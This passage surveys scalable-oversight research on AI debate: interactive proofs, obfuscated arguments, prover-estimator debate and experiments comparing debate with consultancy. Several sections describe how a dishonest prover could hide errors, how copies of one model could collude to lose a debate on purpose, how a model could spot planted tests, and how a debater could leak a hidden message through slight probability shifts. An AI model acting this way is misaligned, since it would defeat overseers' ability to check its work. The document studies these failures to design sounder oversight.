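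Even one false answer makes *F*(*z*) and *O*(*G*(*z*)) different polynomials, which can agree on at most *S* × *k* points, where *S* is the size of the computation and *k* is the oracle's degree. For a computation of a million steps, an oracle of degree 14 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability that a false answer goes undetected is below 1 in 10³¹.

Chen and colleagues intend this for databases, because any table of bits can be extended to such a polynomial. A lawyer still cannot give a verdict at the extra points, so checking the contract has to rely on robustness.

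### Whether human judgement makes tasks robust

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness in tasks that rest on human judgement, because a result that a few human mistakes could overturn means little. For fragile tasks, they suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The contract, the paper's own opening example, doesn't fit because one bad clause among 10,000 changes the answer to Task 1. ε would have to be below 1/10,000, and the clerk would need more than 20,000 spot checks. The answer is still meaningful, since every lawyer might agree that clause 4,312 is ruinous. The client fears a prover that hides this clause, which is a different danger from a lawyer who misreads one.

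Redundancy does not help either. Suppose 25 lawyers read every clause and the majority decides. Changing 13 of the 250,000 answers now reverses the verdict on clause 4,312. That is about 0.005% of the answers, compared with 0.01% when one lawyer read each clause, so the task is slightly less robust. Panels protect against mistakes scattered at random, but not against a liar who can put all 13 false answers on the same clause.

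The client could ask for less, such as a proof that at least 99% of the clauses are acceptable. That claim is much easier to check, but a contract with 100 ruinous clauses would satisfy it.

Robustness suits work in which many judgements add up, such as a review of a large literature. Even then, the clerk has to know that the case is not close. If the lawyer would accept exactly 5,000 clauses, one misstated verdict creates a false majority, and 200 spot checks will almost certainly miss it. For a vote, the clerk can avoid this problem by demanding proof that at least 51% of the clauses are acceptable. If the true figure is 50% or less, any list that meets this demand contains at least 1% false verdicts. However, the clerk will also reject true majorities below 51%.

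A further difficulty is that the proofs assume the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, even though human error was the argument for robustness. The clerk rejects after a single mismatch. If lawyers depart from their usual verdict 1% of the time, 200 checks will produce at least one mismatch in 87% of runs, so an honest prover will usually lose. Sending each checked clause to a panel of five lawyers fixes this, but takes 1,000 human queries.

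Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. So far, the theory mainly covers what follows if a task is robust.

### Robustness compared with the Lipschitz condition

The protocol for noisy judgements also needs a stable computation. It measures stability by *K*, which limits how far the output probability moves when every answer probability shifts a little, whereas robustness concerns a few answers changing completely.

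With fixed judgements, a robust computation always has a moderate *K*. Suppose each answer now has at most a probability δ of being wrong. On average, at most a fraction δ of the answers are wrong, so the probability that more than a fraction ε are wrong is at most δ/ε. The output can change only in that case, so *K* is at most about 1/ε.

The reverse does not hold. If the output is the lawyer's verdict on clause 4,312, then *K* is about 1, yet changing that one answer reverses the result. The clerk needs no prover here, because he already knows which clause matters. A second prover becomes valuable when the result depends on one clause and the clerk doesn't know which.

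Task 1 with panels is such a case. In the table below, we assume that lawyers agree with each other about every clause. In the second and third rows, we also assume that they accept every clause. Each computation collects answers about all 10,000 clauses.

| Question | Smallest share of answers that can change the result | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Is clause 4,312 acceptable? | 0.01% | 1 |
| Does every clause pass, with one reading each? | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
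| Does every clause pass, with 25 readings each? | about 0.005% | about 5 |
| Do most clauses pass, when 75% are acceptable? | about 25% | about 3 |

Panels reduce *K* from 10,000 to 5 because scattered doubts rarely add up to a majority against any one clause. One prover gains nothing from this. A cheat can pretend that a whole panel voted the other way on one clause, and by the replay argument the clerk must still consult lawyers about at least 3,334 clauses. With two provers, one panel of 25 lawyers is enough. (The general protocol for noisy judgements would need about 500 million human queries at *K* = 5.)

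On robust tasks the second prover adds much less. With fixed judgements, two provers need one human query and a single prover needs 200. A client who trusts neither model might prefer to pay for the extra queries, about 17 hours of a lawyer's time, rather than rely on the opposing prover to be honest.

### Choosing the better of two models

A developer may have two models that imitate the lawyer and want to know which does it better. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies such choices. In its example, two models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer often means making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope.

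The verifier, whom they call the learner, can put questions to two models and to a *ground truth*, which here is the lawyer. A question is a string of *d* bits, so there are 2ᵈ possible questions. A model's *loss* is the probability that it answers a random question wrongly. Two provers advise the learner, and at least one of them follows the protocol. With probability at least 1 − β, the learner's choice must satisfy

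loss of the chosen model ≤ α × (loss of the better model) + η.

The number α sets how much worse the choice may be in proportion, and η allows a fixed amount of extra error.

In the easy case, α = 1 and, say, η = 1%. Without provers, the learner would draw on the order of 1/η² = 10,000 random questions, get the lawyer's answers, and choose the model with fewer mistakes. With provers, the lawyer needs to answer only one of these questions. The learner sends the questions to both provers, who report what the lawyer would answer. Where the reports agree, the answer is right, because one prover is honest. At the first disagreement, the learner asks the lawyer that question and from then on uses only the reports of the prover who was right.

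A single prover could also report the answers, as in an earlier protocol by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff. To catch a lie, the learner would then need its own true answers to about 1/η questions, hidden among the others. For η = 1% that is about 100 human queries, so competition saves roughly as much here as it does on a robust computation.

The gain is far larger when both models are very accurate. When *d* = 30, there are about a billion possible questions. Suppose they are all equally likely, and one model is wrong on 100 of them and the other on 200 different ones. The second model makes twice as many mistakes, but the two disagree on only 300 questions, so a random sample will almost never include one. The main result of Canetti and colleagues covers this situation, with η = 0 and α = 1 + ε for any ε above zero.

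Only the disagreements matter, since everywhere else the models are right or wrong together. In the example, the better model is wrong on a third of them. In general, if one model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the other's, the better model is wrong on less than ½ − ε/(2(2 + ε)) of the disagreements. A random sample of disagreements is then enough to identify the better model, and the sample size needed grows like 1/ε².

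But the learner can't find the disagreements alone, and each prover would like to supply the ones that flatter its favourite. *Certifiable sampling* takes the choice away from them:

1. The provers establish how many disagreements there are by the halving method, applied to totals. After 30 rounds the learner checks a single question.
2. The learner draws a random number between 1 and 300, say 117.
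3. A prover names the 117th disagreement in numerical order.
4. The learner checks that the models disagree there, and uses halving again to confirm that exactly 116 disagreements come before it.

When some questions are more likely than others, the provers add up probabilities instead of counting. The learner then gets the true answers to the sampled questions from the provers, as in the easy case, and needs at most one query to the ground truth. If some errors are more serious than others, α rises to 3 + ε, because one serious error can outweigh many minor ones.

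A learner with a single prover still has to search for the disagreements between the two models itself. The prover could show one disagreement on which the model it favours is right and hide two on which that model is wrong, and the learner would have to try a large share of the billion questions to find them. Canetti and colleagues say that a learner with one prover would need the ground truth at almost every point to do as well as with two. But a learner that could run both models on all 2ᵈ questions would find the disagreements without any prover, and would then need the lawyer only for a sample of them.

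Competition also has limits here, because the learner must be able to choose which question to put to the ground truth. Canetti and colleagues prove that a learner given only random questions with their true answers needs on the order of 1/η of them, even with two provers. The proof uses another replay, in which each prover argues as if its favourite were right, and the learner can't tell which is lying until a disputed question comes up.

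The provers may have to run both models on every possible question. This is easy for 10,000 clauses but infeasible for *d* = 100. No protocol avoids this in general. Suppose each model answers yes to one secret question and no to all others, and the ground truth matches one of the two models. Nobody can tell which model is correct without finding a secret question, which takes on the order of 2ᵈ attempts.

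The problem remains hard even when the models' code is visible. For any logical formula, one model can answer yes when the formula and its first variable are both true, and the other when the formula is true and the first variable is false. One of the two is chosen at random as the ground truth. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, the models differ, and a learner with η = 0 has to identify the right one. If no setting does, both models always answer no and the learner can only guess. Playing this game repeatedly reveals whether the formula can be true, so the provers or the learner must take nearly as long as the fastest method for that problem, 3-SAT. Canetti and colleagues assume that 3-SAT takes exponential time, which would be false if the results cited by Guan and colleagues hold up. The bound for models with hidden code does not depend on that assumption.

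Provers can be fast when the models are simple in a known way. If each model depends on only *j* of the *d* input bits, and everyone knows which ones, the provers' running time grows like 2²ʲ instead of 2ᵈ. This is polynomial in *d* when *j* is near log *d*, while a learner without provers still needs on the order of 2ʲ steps.

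## What the guarantee assumes about provers and judges

Two competing provers can settle a dispute about 10,000 clauses with one human query if the opponent can find the bad clause, both provers correctly predict the lawyer's judgement, both try to win, and the lawyer judges the disputed clause correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the clerk may reach the wrong verdict without seeing anything unusual in the debate.

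### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that came up in debates between people. Two debaters argued for different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge who knew less physics. The judges were paid online workers who had passed a short test of critical reasoning and had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims. The debate then moved to one of the disputed claims, and this was repeated until the debate reached a claim simple enough for the judge.

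Dishonest debaters could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics question they were studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement X that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims "X" and "if X, then F", which together imply F. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing whether X is true.

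The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, Y and Z:

1. If Y, then X.
2. If claim 1 is true, then X.
3. If Z, then "if X, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if X, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 imply X, and claims 3 and 4 imply "if X, then F". Again, exactly one claim is false:

| X | Y | Z | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | 1 |
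| false | false | either | 2 |
| true | either | true | 3 |
| true | either | false | 4 |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After 14 rounds there are 16,384 claims, and an opponent who has to guess in each round has a 1 in 16,384 chance of finding the false one.

Honest arguments can also be this long, so a judge who distrusted every argument of this length would distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and for many of these claims, a single error could have undermined the conclusion. To side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

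The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater defends a long argument, and the other says that it must contain an error but can't say where. If the judge accepts this objection, a liar can use it to defeat any long honest argument, but if the judge dismisses it, a debater can win with an obfuscated argument.

The doubly-efficient protocols avoid the problem by requiring A to write out every step that a person would need to check, so B can always find an error by redoing the work. The full argument must therefore be short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works but believed many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident from long experience, and explaining that confidence to a layperson in small, checkable steps could take far more time than anyone has.

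### When only the AI's version is short

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this situation by adding a second oracle to represent what the AI has learned. This oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some that people can't. Either oracle may answer "I don't know". Each answer that only the AI knows can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge. On a standard assumption about physical computers, the expansion lengthens the work only polynomially, but even squaring the length can make the work too long to write out.

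Suppose the AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full transcript then has a million steps. In a shorter version of the debate, A would write only the 1,000 AI steps. B would dispute one, A would expand it into 1,000 human steps, and B would point to an error among them. A would write 2,000 steps instead of a million.

This fails if A can fill the short transcript with claims that neither prover can check. A and B may both know that one of the 1,000 claims is false without knowing which. B would then have to expand all of them, which again takes a million steps.

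For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still say that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, and encryption relies on that being hard. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work in practice, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why a prime test is easier to check than a search for factors.

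One proposed defence lets B test whether A knows what it claims to know. B chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in a certain range. B already knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, B has shown that A makes claims about factors without knowing whether they are true.

For this to work, B must be able to produce questions with known answers that A can't distinguish from the real ones. This is easy with products of primes but not with every problem. In a *proof-of-work* puzzle, for example, the solver gets one string and must find a second, such that hashing the two together gives a fixed result that is the same for every puzzle. B can't make up such a puzzle together with its solution, because finding even one pair of strings that gives the fixed result is hard. If B could choose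 the result, it could just pick two strings and hash them. A reader also pointed out that the copy of A could answer "I don't know". This would count against A only if the test question were about as hard as the real one, and nobody had a workable definition of similar difficulty.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require B to find the error. A is the *prover*, who makes claims, and B is the *estimator*, who states how likely they are to be true. The first version of this work appeared in June 2025. The debate goes as follows:

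1. A answers the main question yes or no, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes. The verifier draws yes or no with that probability, and A earns a small payment if the result matches its answer.
2. A says whether B's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. B states the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims.
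4. The verifier draws one combination using B's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. A scores points if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction A named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. B's score is always the negative of A's.
5. A picks one subclaim. B's probability for it becomes the figure to test, and the debate returns to step 2.
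6. After a fixed number of rounds, the verifier compares B's last probability with a human judgement.

Suppose A splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. B can say that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Every combination the verifier draws then makes the main claim false, which agrees with B's earlier view. A has to pick a subclaim that B called 90% likely to be true. If A bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. Under the older rules, B would have had to name the false subclaim and would usually have failed.

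B must give probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims because the subclaims depend on each other. If B gave each subclaim a 90% probability and treated them as independent, all ten would be true in about 35% of draws, which would contradict B's position that the main claim is false.

An honest A must also be able to win, and this requires *stability*. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is 4. If the claim is that *q* true subclaims are all true, ρ is *q*, because an error in any one of them changes the answer.

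Without stability, a dishonest B could give a badly wrong probability for the main claim and then give probabilities for the subclaims that are so nearly correct that A could gain almost nothing from each error. The protocol also multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round to make up for A's earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for debates with *d* rounds of splitting:

- If A knows the answers to all its subclaims and its way of splitting the claims is stable, A can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average, whatever B does.
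- Against any A, some B needs only moderately more computation than A and limits A's average score to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions that A answers correctly.

A therefore does best by answering correctly. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, A is wrong on only a small fraction of questions. The computation B needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims A splits a claim into. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so A has to split its claims into a few parts at a time.

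The June 2025 version had an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 version fixed it by changing the definition of stability, which now limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

The protocol has two drawbacks. B can no longer argue, so if it knows of a court ruling that makes clause 4,312 unenforceable, it can lower its probability but can't tell the judge about the ruling. An honest A also loses if it can defend the truth only with an unstable argument. Stability affects only whether true arguments can win, so a liar gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

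The method saves nothing on the contract. Splitting "every clause is acceptable" in half 14 times gives ρ = 2 in each round, so the training signal becomes noticeable only after on the order of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 debates, which is more than the number of clauses. The same holds for the odd-or-even task. The earlier protocols handle both tasks better because A can easily write out the full transcript.

The guarantee against a dishonest A holds only on average over many questions, and B may need a strategy tailored to that particular A. In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed both restrictions for the same class of stable problems. B now either shows that A's argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the protocol. Whichever debater is right can win by following the rules, whatever the other does. Suppose a claim rests on a vote among 99 subclaims, each of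 which rests on another 99, for three levels in all, with about two thirds true in each vote. The bottom level has 970,299 claims, but if the main claim is false, B reaches a false one there with probability at least about 1 in 64 (4³).

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such problems if it uses human judgement only as a black box. Better debate rules are therefore not enough for long arguments that depend on every step and that neither debater can check in full. A protocol would have to rely on some known pattern in human judgements, which the theory was meant to avoid.

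### Mistakes that both provers share

The theorems assume that the provers predict the lawyer's verdicts correctly. Suppose both provers are honest but wrongly predict that the lawyer would accept clause 4,312. A lists the clause as acceptable, B sees no error, and the clerk never sends it to the lawyer.

If only one prover makes this mistake, the protocol still works well: when B alone notices that the clause is bad, it names the clause and wins. The danger depends on how often the provers are wrong about the same clauses. Suppose each mispredicts 1% of the verdicts, or 100 of the 10,000. They will share about one error if their errors are independent, but all 100 if they are copies of the same model and make identical predictions.

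Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. They are writing about research done by AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to two debaters built from one model. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods such as debate will be enough, because those methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

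The clerk can look for shared mistakes by sending the lawyer some clauses that nobody disputes. If there are 100 shared mistakes, 100 random checks find at least one of them 63% of the time, but that falls to 1% if there is only one. These rates are the same as with a single prover, because B adds no information on the clauses where it repeats A's mistakes. Using two models with different training data should help, but only to the extent that their errors differ.

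### Honesty as a winning strategy

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the same computational abilities, that one of them must tell the truth, and that both must be "properly incentivized to debate". They find the truthfulness assumption particularly worrying.

The objection about equal ability is weaker for the doubly-efficient protocols. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* emphasizes that the prover with the true answer needs little more computation than the task itself, even if the opponent uses unlimited computation. A small model that can work through 10,000 clauses can therefore defeat a far more capable liar. The objection is stronger for arguments that are too long to write out. In prover-estimator debate, for example, B may need more computation than A.

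B can win by pointing to A's lie, so it only has to aim to win, not to be truthful, provided it has learned how to find the lie. The theorems establish only that a winning strategy exists, not that B has learned it.

This gap is especially clear in the proof for prover-estimator debate. To show that a good B exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by gradually adjusting its probabilities until A can't distinguish them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could use this procedure on a problem whose answers are unknown. For training, they recommend updating B several times for each update to A, so that A always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. How well this works has to be tested experimentally.

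Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that learning should be central to the theory. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come less from raw computing power than from facts and patterns it has learned. They note that earlier work on training debaters treated the judge's rules as a fixed part of the game and assumed that equilibrium play gives correct answers. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides from the verdicts alone.

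In one of the paper's examples, two debaters, A and B, face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. A gives an answer and one of two arguments, and B replies "yes" or "no". One of the arguments is sound and leads the judge to the right answer whatever B replies. If A uses the other argument, the judge adopts B's reply. At the start, neither debater knows the right answer or which argument is sound.

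A starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another combination after a loss. If B always contradicts A, A makes 1.5 wrong attempts on average before settling on the right answer. If B always agrees with A, A has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. A then wins every time and keeps the wrong answer, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong.

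One common measure of success does not penalise a B that always agrees with A. It considers only how many debates B could lose in the worst case, and by that measure every strategy is equally bad, because A might always have the right answer and the sound argument. Lechner and colleagues instead count only the losses that B could have avoided, which gives B a reason to contradict A whenever this could change the verdict.

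Even with this improved measure, opposed debaters can learn badly. In another constructed example, the debaters can tell from the start that the right answer to every question except one is "no". The argument that protects this answer from attack changes unpredictably from question to question, so A can give the right answer and still lose about half the time. Opposed debaters can end up wrong on half the questions, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

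These examples show what can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. Cooperation can't simply replace opposition, because it requires debaters who want the judge to reach the right answer, and the clerk needs a second prover because the first may not want that.

### Copies that work together

Because a debate is a zero-sum game, two provers who care only about winning cannot both benefit from a secret agreement. But an AI system might also care about something outside the debate, such as getting the client to sign a contract with a ruinous clause. If both provers want this, B can ignore clause 4,312 and lose on purpose.

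Copies of one model would not need to exchange messages to do this. Each could predict what the other would do, and they might have the same goals. Cross-examination offers little protection, since separate copies of A can all give the false answers that fit the planned transcript. B is supposed to use these answers to expose A but does not try to.

For the clerk, such a pair is no better than a single prover. The cheating prover in the replay argument could write both sides of the debate, so the clerk again needs at least 3,334 human queries to check the contract.

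The theorems exclude this case by assuming that whichever prover has the true answer plays to win. Chen and colleagues identify the difficulty when they require that models have the right incentives to debate, but no proof shows how a developer could ensure that they do. A developer could partly test for this by planting a clause that the lawyer has already rejected and checking whether B reports it. However, a model that recognized the test could report planted clauses and ignore real ones.

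### Judges who are wrong in the same way

So far, the lawyer's verdicts have defined the right answer. If the client instead cares about whether a clause will actually cause harm, the lawyer can be wrong, and a debate at best reproduces the lawyer's mistakes. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes such systematic errors from random noise. Asking more people reduces noise but does not correct a mistake that most of them make.

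Larger panels can make systematic errors worse. Suppose 60% of lawyers misunderstand a new law and would accept a clause that the law prohibits. One lawyer chosen at random would be wrong 60% of the time, while the majority of a randomly chosen panel of 25 would be wrong about 85% of the time.

Competition also makes rare errors more important, because B chooses which clause the lawyer reads. Suppose every clause is harmless, but the lawyer would wrongly reject one of the 10,000. A random spot check would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that clause. If B can predict the mistake, it will name that clause and win every time, so a lawyer who is right about 99.99% of clauses can be wrong in every debate about this contract. B gains nothing, however, by naming a harmful clause that the lawyer would wrongly accept.

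### True evidence, selectively presented

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater proves it with true evidence, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked the judge to decide the cause, and the opponent has no false claim to attack.

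The same can happen with the contract. If four clauses are unacceptable, B can win Task 1 by naming any one of them. B might name the clause that makes the supplier look dishonest and leave out the one that makes the client look careless. B's free choice among the four clauses can carry up to two bits of information that are irrelevant to the verdict.

Holland and colleagues analyse this freedom in the protocol for noisy judgements, in which A states a probability at each step and the rules tolerate small errors. A dishonest A can encode a hidden yes-or-no message by making all its probabilities slightly too high for yes and slightly too low for no. With *K* = 1, A can do this with shifts of less than 1/2,400 (about 0.04 percentage points), and its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the underlying computation outputs yes.

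If each shift has size Δ and the debate has *T* steps, the information that A is sure to reveal grows in proportion to Δ²*T*, until A has revealed the whole message. With shifts of 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. For a debate of 10,000 steps it is below 0.002, so the minimum leak the theorem establishes for a single contract is tiny. The theorem sets no maximum, so more could leak. The result also assumes that every step is uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%.

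The theorem measures how much information a transcript contains about the hidden message, but not whether a judge would notice the message or change any belief because of it. The mathematics therefore captures only part of the danger that the bridge example illustrates.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Averaging over *W* steps exposes constant shifts that are smaller by a factor of √*W*, but makes more work for the verifier. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so a debater could escape the check by alternating between high and low probabilities in a prearranged pattern. The remedy also doesn't address a free choice between equally true pieces of evidence.

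### Checks that people carry out badly

A person may know how to check a step and still get it wrong through haste or fatigue. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a human verifier who makes such mistakes while questioning a single prover. In its main example, an organizer checks an AI-written conference schedule for conflicts by comparing randomly chosen entries with the original records.

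Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass one check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does so. In the worst case, every check that the person bungles lets the false claim through. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The verifier multiplies these bounds over successive checks. It rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts once the product falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues proved that with a 5% limit, the verifier accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the prover adapts its answers during the conversation.

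Each extra check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim. The table assumes that a correct check exposes a false claim half the time and that an honest prover always answers adequately.

| Chance that the person checks correctly | Checks that must pass | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

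The method is practical only if each check has a good chance of exposing an error. If one clause in 10,000 is bad and the verifier checks clauses at random, it needs about 30,000 checks, even if it performs each one perfectly, because random selection picks many clauses more than once.

A second prover can help a fallible person by pointing to the right check. If B names the disputed clause and the person checks it correctly 95% of the time, that one check gives the right verdict 95% of the time. But the 95% must hold for whichever clause B names, including the most confusing one in the contract, so an average measured on typical clauses would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues, who use a single prover, similarly require the person's reliability to hold for every response the prover might give.

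Wrong verdicts do further damage when developers train on them. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, every question has the same correct answer, and the debaters only have to learn whether it is yes or no. For each question, one of the four possible exchanges of arguments misleads the judge. If the judge otherwise follows the rules, cooperating debaters can keep their expected number of mistakes below nine, however many questions they face. If an average of 100 verdicts are corrupted, there is an arrangement of questions and errors for which every strategy makes at least 150 mistakes on average.

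In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 100 wrong labels need not cause many more than 100 mistakes in the long run. With debate, the number of mistakes can be several times larger, and on some tasks it grows in proportion to how hard the task is to learn. Part of the reason is that the debaters see only who won, not the right answer, so a wrong verdict can mislead them about both the question and which arguments deserve to win.

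## Experiments comparing one adviser with two opponents

The theorems leave open whether real provers find each other's errors, and whether real judges rule correctly once they are shown an error. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by comparing judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after a conversation with a single adviser.

### Why the adviser is wrong half the time

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the usual comparison, which they called *consultancy*. One expert, the consultant, argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. A coin toss decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one. The design imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people reward answers that merely sound true.

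The coin toss largely determines how good consultancy looks. Let *s* be the share of sessions in which the consultant defends the right answer, *r* the judge's accuracy in those sessions, and *w* the judge's accuracy in the others. Then

overall accuracy = *s* · *r* + (1 − *s*) · *w*.

If a judge believes every consultant, *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, so the overall accuracy is *s*. That is 50% when a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues, and 90% when the consultant is right nine times out of ten. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the judge has to choose between them.

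In the 2023 experiment, human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so *w* was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, which puts *r* at about 88%. If the consultants had been right 86% of the time instead of 50%, the same judges would have reached 84%, exactly their accuracy in debates. (This assumes that judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way, when they would probably trust it more.)

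Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself.

### The founding studies

Michael and colleagues used hard reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the ten-point advantage for debate was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also not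 fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023 and the team only developed the consultancy condition in June.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer.

A newer model produced a different result within months. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories with GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The human results come from 953 judgements.

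| Study | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Without experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. At least on this task, the result directly supports the hope of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result probably depends on the verified quotations, since without them a debater could invent a different story and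 the judge would have no way to tell.

In hidden-text tasks, the debaters know more than the judge only because they have read the story, so a debate can succeed just by revealing the relevant passage. Kenton and colleagues compared such tasks with others, including mathematics, programming and logic, in which the judge and debaters see the same material. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the same model and three weaker ones judged.

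Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat a judge answering alone when the text was hidden from the judge, but gave little or no advantage when everyone saw the same material.

In open consultancy, the judge was just as convinced when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so the verdict was no evidence that the adviser was right. With an opponent present, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly and much better when it had not. Which protocol works better overall therefore depends again on how often the adviser is wrong.

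### Newer models with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returned to tasks with no hidden text. A *proposer* solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a *critic* agrees or disagrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer without a critic, so nobody has to defend an answer they believe is wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

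The experiments scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. Plain accuracy can be high even for a judge who approves everything. If 90% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of only 47%.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
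| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

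Elasky and colleagues propose that success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge that checks what the critic says. In the last two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and once the judge had the critic's response, it did less checking of its own and reported the disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, but it is close to what the theorems require, namely an opponent who can find the error and a verifier who checks it.

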